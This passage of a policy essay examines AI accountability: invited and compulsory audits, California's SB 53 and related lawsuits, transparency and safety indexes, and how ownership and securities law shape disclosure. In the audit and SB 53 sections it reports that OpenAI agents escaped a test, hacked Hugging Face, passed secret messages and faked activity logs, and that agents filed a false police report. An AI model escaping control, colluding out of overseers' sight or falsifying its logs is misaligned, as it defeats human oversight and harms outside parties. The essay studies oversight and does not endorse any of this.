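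They also propose rules to keep auditors independent. A lead auditor could not own shares in the company, and her fee could not depend on what she found. Audit firms would keep auditing separate from consulting, and people moving between a developer and an auditor would have to wait through a cooling-off period. From the third level up, somebody other than the developer would have to pay for the audit. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would count the refusal against it. That last rule would remove much of the benefit of staying silent, which had few consequences for DeepSeek and Z.ai.

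### Reviews that developers have invited

Most actual reviews have been much shallower. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers at the end of 2025. Those who saw a model before its release rarely had more than a few weeks, and some had only days. Providers sometimes updated a model during the evaluation, or swapped in a weaker one when their servers were busy, without telling the evaluators.

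Government institutes have had some of the best access. The British AI Security Institute and the American CAISI tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. But even in the deepest pilots that Brundage and colleagues knew of, including those by non-profits, evaluators got access to little more than versions of a model without safeguards, its written reasoning, some internal documents and one staff interview. The developer and the evaluator agree on the scope of the evaluation and the right to publish in a contract that the public rarely sees. Readers often learn the results from the developer's system card, and Google DeepMind's cards usually do not name the evaluators.

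METR had more say over publication when it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic chose the subject and wrote the report, but METR read the unredacted version and published its own analysis, so it could tell the public whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at the lowest level of their scale.

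Invited review can also help with open-weight models. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, it showed outside reviewers drafts of its risk assessment, which dealt largely with how dangerous someone could make the model by fine-tuning it. The reviewers criticised the drafts and recommended changes. Anyone could try fine-tuning gpt-oss after the release, but that was too late to influence the decision to publish it.

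The most revealing review so far followed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI let two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the agents had left each other secret messages on a message board and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the board, and 700 joined the attack. Published weights could not have revealed this, because the agents ran on experimental models that OpenAI had not released and the evidence was in OpenAI's internal records.

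In October 2026, METR reported that outsiders with deep access had found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI later said it had widened its coverage.

### Weaknesses of an invited audit

OpenAI also limited what the Hugging Face investigators could examine. They could look only at the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, how far the security failures went, or how well it had investigated and fixed them. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but that nobody had established what OpenAI knew and when. METR and Redwood had to accept OpenAI's conditions or not take part, whereas a forum in Bovens's sense could have insisted on asking about these matters.

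Payment can also make auditors less critical. Before its collapse, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. In other industries, a common warning sign is a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. A firm needs at least seven clients to keep each at or below 15%, and there are few frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues discuss payment by insurers, an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator, but found too little evidence to recommend one. An evaluator who accepts no money may still soften a finding to keep access to the next model.

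Outsiders can repeat a test of GLM-5.3 but not a confidential audit, so they have to decide whether to trust the auditor. Financial auditors have a weak record of detecting fraud, even though they have had far longer than AI auditors to develop their methods.

Auditors are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist organisations employ only a few hundred people full time to evaluate frontier AI. METR has roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. Experts also move between AI developers and the outside groups that scrutinise them. Dean Ball, who criticised the limits on Claude Fable 5, contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing* and then advised the Carnegie Endowment on *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on California's AI law. By the time Carnegie published the report, he had joined OpenAI and one of the report's writers had joined Anthropic.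 Such moves are not evidence of bias, and a long cooling-off period would rule out many of the people best qualified to audit.

### What California's SB 53 requires

Under SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026, the state's attorney general can sometimes punish a company for misleading statements, a power that auditors who work by invitation lack. Ziosi and colleagues describe the law's approach as "trust but verify": developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and the state can check what they say.

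SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The heaviest duties fall on those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Publishing the weights makes no difference, whereas the EU exempts some open models from part of its rules. Small open developers escape because of their size. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight per token, so OPEN-1B needed about

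6 × (1.6 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10¹¹) ≈ 4 × 10²¹ calculations,

or some 26,000 times less than the threshold.

Every covered developer must publish a basic report when it releases a new model. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and report the results of their risk assessments and the role outside evaluators played. These duties concern "catastrophic risk", meaning an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage such risks. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

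According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, large developers must also send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The summaries are confidential, so the public cannot check them, but at least one government body receives information about models that nobody outside the company has used.

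The law forbids covered developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. It also forbids large developers to mislead people about whether they are following their own frameworks. A statement made in good faith is allowed if it was reasonable in the circumstances. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which apply to large developers and go up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that maximum is 0.2% of revenue, while the EU can demand 3%.

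This rule would not cover most of the misleading descriptions in the earlier cases. Meta's use of another model's score to advertise Llama 4 had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and neither did DeepSeek's political censorship or the test questions in Qwen's training data. The rule would probably cover hidden limits like those on Claude Fable 5 only if the developer misdescribed them as part of how it managed such a risk.

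SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to show that a company's records contradict its public statements. The law bars retaliation against employees who report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. But the protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. An engineer on another team who found a false statement would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

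### Alleged breaches and the first lawsuits

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53 in February 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, a "high" cybersecurity risk. The group said OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against deception and sabotage at that level, and that the company seemed to have released the model without them.

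OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It admitted that its framework's wording was ambiguous and that it relied on substitutes because it had no definitive test for this kind of independence. Calvin did not find the wording ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

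Outsiders with the weights could have tested how long the model worked independently, but they could not have determined which safeguards OpenAI had used internally. The dispute also shows a weakness in making companies' own promises binding. It is harder to accuse a developer of breaking a vague framework, and the developer can revise the framework later if it publishes the change and the reasons for it.

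The attack on Hugging Face exposed another gap. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but a state official told lawmakers in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The law's definition of such incidents mostly covers deaths, injuries and certain dangerous kinds of deception outside a test. The Institute for Law and AI thought it far from clear whether OpenAI had to report the attack under SB 53 or similar laws in New York and Illinois. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

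Attorney General Rob Bonta investigated anyway. In late September he served a subpoena on OpenAI, his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16 he sued the company under California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but that it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

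These are still allegations, and California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 so far. But the lawsuit concerns what OpenAI knew before the attack, which METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine. In a civil case, the state can ask a court to order a company to hand over documents and its staff to testify.

Four non-profits sued more AI companies that month. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, SpaceX and Meta as defendants, despite Meta's history of publishing weights. The complaint cites a false report to the Philadelphia police and attempts by AI agents to break into a university library.

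### Making audits compulsory

California has twice come close to requiring outside audits. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made leading developers undergo one every year. An earlier version of SB 53 included annual audits of whether developers followed their own safety rules, according to a California Assembly analysis, but the final law left them out.

Lawmakers tried again on December 7, 2026, with a plan to station independent auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, described in PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). In *RTFB*, on the thezvi blog, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly endorsed the main bill, Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, though he expected its sponsors to fix some technical problems. If AB 1 passes, developers could no longer avoid scrutiny by declining to invite auditors.

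Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to outside evaluations, provided they can find qualified evaluators. Brundage and colleagues noted in January that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed, so several of the best-known publishers of open weights had not accepted this form of outside review.

Congress could still block California's plan. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a draft federal bill, which has not been formally introduced, would override for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development.

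## The Foundation Model Transparency Index: whether open-weight developers disclose more

California and the EU require developers to publish some information about their models, but companies still choose how much else to reveal. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other American universities have measured those choices in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that people build other products on.) In the third edition, from December 2025, the five developers that published weights scored higher on average than the eight that did not, but the lead disappears if IBM and the Israeli company AI21 Labs are removed from the five.

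### How the index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their flagship models. Of the questions, 34 concern what went into the model, such as training data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself and its release, and 36 concern how people use it and how the company deals with misuse. A company earns a point for each question on which it discloses enough detail, whatever that detail reveals. IBM earned one for stating that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million to build. Only one other company, Writer, gave such a figure.

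The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote their own reports, and the researchers wrote reports on six others from public documents, with an AI agent helping to search. Two people scored every answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. All 13 companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised scores by an average of 9.7 points.

The other ten companies got no score. Z.ai did not reply. Nvidia and Microsoft declined to take part, and both later signed the July 2026 letter praising the transparency of open models.

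The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Much of the fall may come from changes to the index, since only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same and the researchers made several of the others harder. Scores may also have been higher in 2024 because every company wrote its own report that year. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs said in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power.

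### The scores of open and closed developers

| Company | Model | Weights | Who wrote the report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Open | Company | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Closed | Company | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Open | Company | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Closed | Researchers | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | Company | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Closed | Company | 39 |
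| OpenAI | o3 | Closed | Company | 35 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | Open | Researchers | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Open | Company | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Open | Researchers | 26 |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | Closed | Researchers | 18 |
| Midjourney | V7 | Closed | Researchers | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Closed | Researchers | 14 |

Open-weight developers average 50 points and closed ones 34.9, but the typical open-weight developer in the index discloses slightly less than the typical closed one. The median score is 32 for open-weight developers and 37 for closed ones, and the open-weight developers DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba rank eighth, ninth and tenth.

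| Companies compared | Open, mean | Closed, mean | Open, median | Closed, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 50.0 | 34.9 | 32 | 37 |
| Without IBM | 38.8 | 34.9 | 31.5 | 37 |
| Without IBM and Writer | 38.8 | 29.6 | 31.5 | 35 |
| Mistral counted as open | 44.7 | 37.3 | 31.5 | 39 |

IBM alone accounts for about three-quarters of the open developers' lead in mean score. Removing only IBM is a harsh test, because it drops the highest-scoring open developer but keeps Writer, the highest-scoring closed one. With both IBM and Writer removed, open developers still lead by nine points on the mean but trail on the median. With IBM and AI21 Labs removed instead, the open mean falls to 29.7, below the closed mean.

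The result also depends on which model the researchers scored for each developer. Mistral had published the weights of an earlier model, Mistral 7B, but it counts as closed because the researchers scored Medium 3, whose weights it did not release. Moving Mistral to the open group halves that group's lead, though one of its open models might have scored higher than Medium 3's 18. OpenAI released gpt-oss but counts as closed because the researchers scored o3.

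Publishing weights earns a developer one point directly and makes two others easy to earn, for describing the model's basic properties and its detailed architecture, since anyone who downloads the model can see its size and architecture. All five open developers earned both of these points. Writer was the only closed company to earn the point for basic properties, and no closed company earned the one for detailed architecture. Removing all three points from each open developer's score lowers their average to 47, so the scoring rules explain only a little of the gap between open and closed developers.

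### What each group discloses

Wan and colleagues report that open developers scored higher on average than closed ones in all three parts of the index, with the largest lead on what went into the model. Scores for individual topics are more mixed. This table shows each group's average share of points, then compares three well-known open developers with three well-known closed ones.

| Topic | All open | All closed | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
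|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company got its training data | 52% | 18% | 22% | 22% |
| Computing power used | 40% | 17% | 26% | 4% |
| Basic facts about the model | 80% | 13% | 75% | 8% |
| Risks | 40% | 28% | 13% | 47% |
| Safeguards in the model | 32% | 40% | 7% | 67% |
| Monitoring after release | 40% | 45% | 10% | 57% |

The three well-known open developers disclose much more about how they built their models than the three well-known closed ones, which disclose much more about risks and safeguards. The two groups are equally secretive about where their training data came from. People who download Llama 4 or R1 can at least measure many of the risks themselves.

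Closed developers also average higher on four of the six topics with published scores in the part of the index about use. Across those six topics, they averaged 16.4 of 33 points, against 15.8 for open developers. Any lead for open developers in that part must come from its three remaining questions, about internal oversight, whistleblower protection and promises to governments.

Some of this difference is expected because an open-weight developer cannot monitor copies on other people's machines. But it could still publish a way to report security flaws or promise not to sue researchers who look for them. Alibaba and DeepSeek earned none of the seven points for monitoring, while IBM, which also releases open weights, earned all seven.

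None of the 13 companies, including all five open developers, adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Customers therefore could not tell from these disclosures how much test scores reflected memorization. Researchers later found such overlap in OLMo 3's training data. The index excludes non-profits such as OLMo 3's developer, Ai2, which publish their training data.

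### Other explanations for the gap

Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored far higher than the rest. Wan and colleagues put IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon in this group, which averaged 68 points, while the other nine companies averaged 28.6. A bank that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's legal risk, so it has more reason to ask where the training data came from than someone using a chatbot to plan a holiday.

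Selling mainly to businesses explains much of the open developers' lead, because two of the five open developers do so, compared with two of the eight closed ones. Among the remaining companies, open and closed developers score about the same, averaging 29.7 and 28.0. Among the four that sell mainly to businesses, the open developers, IBM and AI21 Labs, average 80.5 and the closed ones, Writer and Amazon, average 55.5, but four companies are a small sample.

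Companies that wrote a report also scored much higher, averaging 54 points against 25 for those that did not. They could reveal facts that the researchers had no way to find, such as how their staff were organised, and they were probably more open to begin with. Open developers lead both among companies that wrote reports (64 to 47) and among those that did not (29 to 23), so the reports do not explain their advantage.

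Scores differ less by region. The nine American companies average 43 points and the other four average 35.5, but without IBM the American average falls to 36.5. Wan and colleagues caution that they may have missed some information in other languages, and that Chinese companies may be accountable to their government in ways the questions do not cover.

Thirteen companies are too few to establish that publishing weights causes developers to disclose more. There are 1,287 ways to divide these scores into a group of five and a group of eight. In 199 of them, or about 15%, the group of five averages at least 50, so a lead as large as the open developers' could easily arise by chance. The companies also chose whether to publish weights. One that wants businesses to trust it may publish both its weights and its methods for that reason, without either decision causing the other.

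Changes within companies are slightly more informative. Meta published its flagship's weights in both years, yet its score fell from 60 to 31. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. IBM also kept its weights open, and its score rose from 64 to 95. Mistral's score fell from 55 to 18 when the researchers switched from assessing an open model to a closed one, which fits the case for open weights. But Mistral also stopped writing its own report, and the index's questions changed for all three companies.

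### Grades for safety practices

Closed developers do better on safety practices. Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026. They used public material gathered up to June 3 and a survey that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. The index has 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, protection for whistleblowers and plans for preventing an AI catastrophe.

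| Company | Grade | Score out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

The institute does not classify companies by whether they release their weights. If Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral count as open-weight developers because of their past releases, they average 0.77, a D-, and the four closed developers average 1.90, just below a C. If Meta counts as closed, the open-weight average is 0.64 and the closed average is 1.78. xAI, a closed developer, also failed, so keeping weights private does not guarantee a good grade.

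The two indexes conflict less than they seem to. IBM and AI21 Labs, whose scores give open developers their lead on transparency, are not among the nine companies the institute graded. The eight companies in both indexes rank similarly, except that DeepSeek does much worse on safety.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports Mistral's objection that the safety index penalises open-source work. The objection is fair for one indicator, protecting a model's safeguards from fine-tuning, because nobody can yet do that reliably for a model whose weights are public. But Mistral and DeepSeek also got an F for their safety frameworks, while Meta got a C-, and a company can write a framework whether or not it publishes weights.

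The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and its indicators reflect this. Companies get credit for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence and for answering the institute's own survey, neither of which makes a model safer. Each expert also chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot work out how a company got its result. Wan and colleagues' yes-or-no scores are easier to check and dispute.

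### Disclosure without an answer

Both teams relied mainly on what companies published or chose to tell them, and neither could search a company's records. Wan and colleagues credited Meta with disclosing tests of Llama 4's abilities, although the model's best-known result came from a version that Meta never released. To get that credit, a company only had to publish test results.

The Future of Life Institute used news reports as well as companies' documents, and the two sometimes differed. For example, its experts found Meta's written whistleblower policy reasonable but thought Meta undermined it by enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising the company. The experts could not, however, grade what nobody had yet reported. Anthropic got a B+ for sharing information, the highest grade for any company in any area. Six days after the institute stopped collecting evidence, Anthropic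 released Claude Fable 5 with hidden limits. People learned of the limits from Anthropic's own system card, so the grade was not necessarily wrong, but readers could not have learned of the limits from the grade.

In Bovens's terms, the people who compile these indexes are a weak forum. They ask questions, sometimes get answers, and publish judgements. Wan and colleagues write that their questions led companies to reveal how they protect their weights from theft, and that eight of the 13 now disclose this. But a bad score is the only penalty the compilers can impose. The institute's experts criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. The public could see those changes, but the experts could not hold the companies to their original promises.

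A company can also sometimes avoid a low score by declining to report. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that the share of companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The researchers scored six of the companies that declined, but not the other ten.

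## Meta, Z.ai, Ai2 and Anthropic: separating shareholder incentives from closed access

The transparency scores suggested that a company's customers may matter more than whether it publishes weights. Its owners may matter too. The best-known non-profits publish their weights, as we would expect if investors' desire for a return were the main reason other developers keep theirs private. But listed companies publish some models' weights and sell other models closed, which that explanation doesn't predict.

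| Owner | Leading models closed | Weights published | Weights, data and code published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed company | Google | Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba, Nvidia | |
| Listed public benefit corporation | Anthropic | | |
| Private public benefit corporation | OpenAI | | |
| Other private company | Writer, Midjourney | DeepSeek | Hugging Face |
| Non-profit | | | Ai2, EleutherAI |

Z.ai's shares have traded in Hong Kong since January 2026. Anthropic's began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, after a share sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. OpenAI became a public benefit corporation (a company with shareholders and a stated public purpose) in October 2025, and observers expect it to list next year, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

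Some companies could fit into two categories. Lambert (2026) notes in *Open Language Models* that OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4 have a permissive open licence. Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of the training data for its Nemotron models.

The table has no non-profit with a closed leading model, which would be the best test of whether closed access causes trouble without shareholders. The nearest example is from February 2019, when OpenAI, then still a non-profit, withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It announced a profit-making arm a month later and released the full model that November. Because OpenAI was about to seek investors, its decision is a poor guide to how a charity would behave.

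A developer without shareholders can still have reasons to exaggerate. Ai2 has no investors but needs to persuade funders and politicians. In July, it wrote "We're not here to make profits" in an article that overstated how much outside research had depended on its fully open releases. The article also called for policies that would help smaller research institutions build advanced models.

### Meta's changes of strategy

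AI companies with different owners also differ in country, size and customers, so the effect of ownership is hard to separate from the rest. Meta allows a cleaner comparison because it changed its policy on weights twice under the same control. It has been a listed company since 2012 and earns nearly all its money from advertising. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each.

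Meta published weights for every main Llama release from 2023 to April 2025. After Llama 4 disappointed, it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer and offered pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars to new staff. Muse Spark, the first model from the reorganised laboratories, was closed. *Life After Llama* reports that this worried developers, many of whom had built projects on Llama.

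On August 10, 2026, Meta changed course again. It released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a laptop, and promised to do the same for the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2. In a 6,500-word essay published with the launch, Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, Fortune (2026) reported.

That principle also applied when Meta was keeping Muse Spark closed. Meta's weak position in the market is a more likely explanation for its return to open models. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) describes the company's AI strategy as struggling, and Calcalist's *The battle over open AI models intensifies* calls Meta an underdog with an interest in stopping a few companies from dominating. But Meta was also behind when it turned to closed models, so weakness alone can't explain both decisions. Perhaps it expected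 its expensive new team to catch up, then returned to open models after Chinese developers had won over Llama's former audience. The timing is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

The licences also fit a commercial motive, because Meta gave up control of its small model, Glimmer, but kept a claim on the business that larger hosts do with the stronger one, Muse Spark Open. Glimmer has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to Thurrott's *Meta Releases Open Source, Open Weight Version*, so anyone can host it. Lambert reports that companies selling access to Muse Spark Open need a separate agreement with Meta above a threshold of $20 million.

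People who had downloaded Llama could keep using it after Meta turned to closed models, but they couldn't get the weights of its successor. Publishing one model's weights therefore doesn't commit a developer to publishing the next model's.

### When a company gains by releasing a model

Lambert lists several reasons people support open models, including big companies' wish to "commoditize their complements". Complements are products people use together, such as cars and petrol. If one becomes cheaper, customers have more left to spend on the other.

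AI models and computing power are complements. Suppose a business will pay up to $10 to have a task done, and the task needs both. The most a cloud company can charge for the computing is then

$10 − price of the model

The limit is $4 if the model costs $6, and $10 if the model is free. Competition between cloud companies may keep the price well below that limit, but cheaper models would still bring them more customers.

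A company that mainly sells access to its own model is in the opposite position, because it loses customers to free rivals. Companies' positions on the open letter of July 2026 match these interests fairly well.

| Company | What it mainly sells | Likely effect of good free models | The July letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | More organisations need chips | Signed |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing | More demand for its cloud | Signed |
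| Meta | Advertising | Weaker rivals in AI | Signed |
| Hugging Face | Services for sharing and using open models | More users | Signed |
| Google | Advertising, cloud computing and closed models | Mixed | Signed later |
| OpenAI | Access to closed models | Lost customers | Signed later |
| Anthropic | Access to closed models | Lost customers | Did not sign |

OpenAI is the main exception. Its spokesperson told Axios that advances in Chinese open models "are not an argument against openness" (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*). But Calcalist cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic had both lobbied American regulators about the risks of open models, particularly Chinese ones. OpenAI also signed a letter in favour of openness, but the letter did not oblige the company to release its best models.

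David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned that safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. Anthropic would gain from such rules, just as Nvidia gains from opposing them. Although these interests don't show that either company's argument is wrong, they are a reason to give more weight to evidence from people who sell neither models nor chips, such as the British and American government institutes that tested GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

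### Whether returns depend on keeping the weights private

Supporters of open weights can reply that separating ownership from access makes little difference in practice. An investor in a company that sells access needs the weights to stay private, because the company has to recover the cost of training:

(price − running cost) × quantity sold ≥ training cost

If training cost $1 billion and the company earns $2 above its running costs on every million tokens, it has to sell 500 trillion tokens to break even. If the weights are public, other companies can host the same model without paying for its training. Competition then pushes the price towards the running cost, and the left side of the formula towards zero.

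Anthropic's finances show how strong this pressure can be. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its third-quarter 2026 revenue at $16.8 billion, which means the commitments equal about twelve years of revenue at that rate. A company with such commitments can hardly give away its main product. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) writes that some open-weight laboratories have also had trouble raising money because investors are less keen on companies that give their weights away. He proposes that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety.

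The reply is largely right for companies like Anthropic, but much weaker for those that earn their money elsewhere, such as Meta and Nvidia. A licence can also let a developer release weights publicly and keep some claim on hosting revenue, as Kimi K3's does with a $20 million threshold like Muse Spark Open's. Lambert cautions that many of these terms are untested in court.

Developers can also charge for running a model that others are free to host. Mozilla reports that in August, DeepSeek's models overtook Google's as the most requested on OpenRouter, and DeepSeek raised its list prices for output to 2.3 to 4.6 times their previous level. Other hosts serve some of the OpenRouter requests for DeepSeek's models, so DeepSeek does not earn money from all of them.

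Even a company whose profit depends on exclusivity only needs to keep its weights from competitors and the public. Anthropic could let auditors run white-box tests on its servers, or read its internal test results, without losing customers to a free copy of the model. Investors' need for a return therefore explains why Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, but not why it hid the limits on Claude Fable 5 from paying customers.

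### What securities law makes a company disclose

A company that sells shares to the American public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whether or not it publishes weights. The statement describes its business, finances, management and main risks. After listing, the company must also file annual and quarterly reports and announce certain events within days, including any cyberattack it judges important to investors.

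The SEC's staff review a registration statement but don't vouch for it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus. Much of the pressure to be accurate comes from the threat of lawsuits. If the registration statement contains an important falsehood or a misleading omission, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. They can also sue its directors and the banks that sold the shares, but the directors and banks can defend themselves by showing that they took reasonable care.

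Investors usually have a harder case over statements made after the listing, because they have to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly and that they lost money as a result. The SEC can bring its own cases, and prosecutors can charge people with deliberate fraud. But a customer or bystander who never traded the shares cannot sue for damages under these laws.

The law also covers only information that a reasonable investor would consider important. Meta advertised Llama 4 with another model's score, which misled people choosing a model, but a shareholder seeking compensation would have had to show that the score affected the share price.

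Meta has already faced one case of this kind. In 2019, when it was still called Facebook, it paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had told investors somebody *might* misuse its users' data when it knew somebody already had. On the same day, the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, announced a $5 billion penalty over the company's treatment of users' privacy. The SEC's case was about what Facebook had told investors. If Facebook had described the misuse to them accurately, the SEC would have had no case, even though the harm to users would have been the same.

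### What a public benefit corporation owes, and to whom

An ordinary American company's directors mainly owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct materially affects and its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

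The duty to balance these interests is hard to enforce. Delaware law generally protects directors who make an informed decision without a personal stake in it, unless no sensible person would have approved the decision. In *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom*, AP reporter Ortutay (2026) cites experts who say Anthropic's arrangements leave it wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

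Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty. Together they must own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes Anthropic as a $1 trillion company, and 2% of that is $20 billion. Listing its shares therefore made Anthropic's public-benefit duty much easier for shareholders to enforce. A person harmed by Claude still can't sue under this rule unless she owns shares and meets the threshold, alone or with other shareholders, though she may have a claim under other laws.

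Delaware also requires the company to report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years. Chakravorti (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that Anthropic's disclosures so far describe effort rather than results. Willison (2026) points out that a public benefit corporation doesn't have to file the yearly public tax documents that American non-profits do. In that respect, the public can learn more about the finances of Ai2, a non-profit, than it could about Anthropic's before the share sale.

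### Investors as a forum

Investors are closer to a forum in Bovens's sense than most groups that examine AI models. Anthropic had to give them detailed information before it could sell them shares. They can question its executives, decline to buy shares, sell the ones they own, or sue, but they have almost no power to outvote its founders.

Anthropic's co-founders control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, so ordinary investors, who get one vote per share, cannot outvote them even if they all vote together. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the directors. By Mowshowitz's reading, the founders can also overrule the trust if employees side with them.

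Investors' influence over Anthropic comes less from their votes than from the company's need for their money. Much the same is true of Meta, where Zuckerberg can outvote all other shareholders. People who blame "shareholders" for a company's conduct may be objecting to its founders, who own shares themselves and also want to beat their competitors.

Some public officials put pressure on Anthropic before its share sale. In October, Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller, who helps oversee the city's public pension funds, asked the company to pause its listing until it had dealt with concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. Anthropic contacted him within days, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026), which cited a post on X. In November,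 officials from five Democratic-led states pressed Anthropic to explain how its warnings of catastrophe fitted with its plan to sell shares, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic上市前遭质疑 美国五州民主党官员要求提高透明度* (2026).

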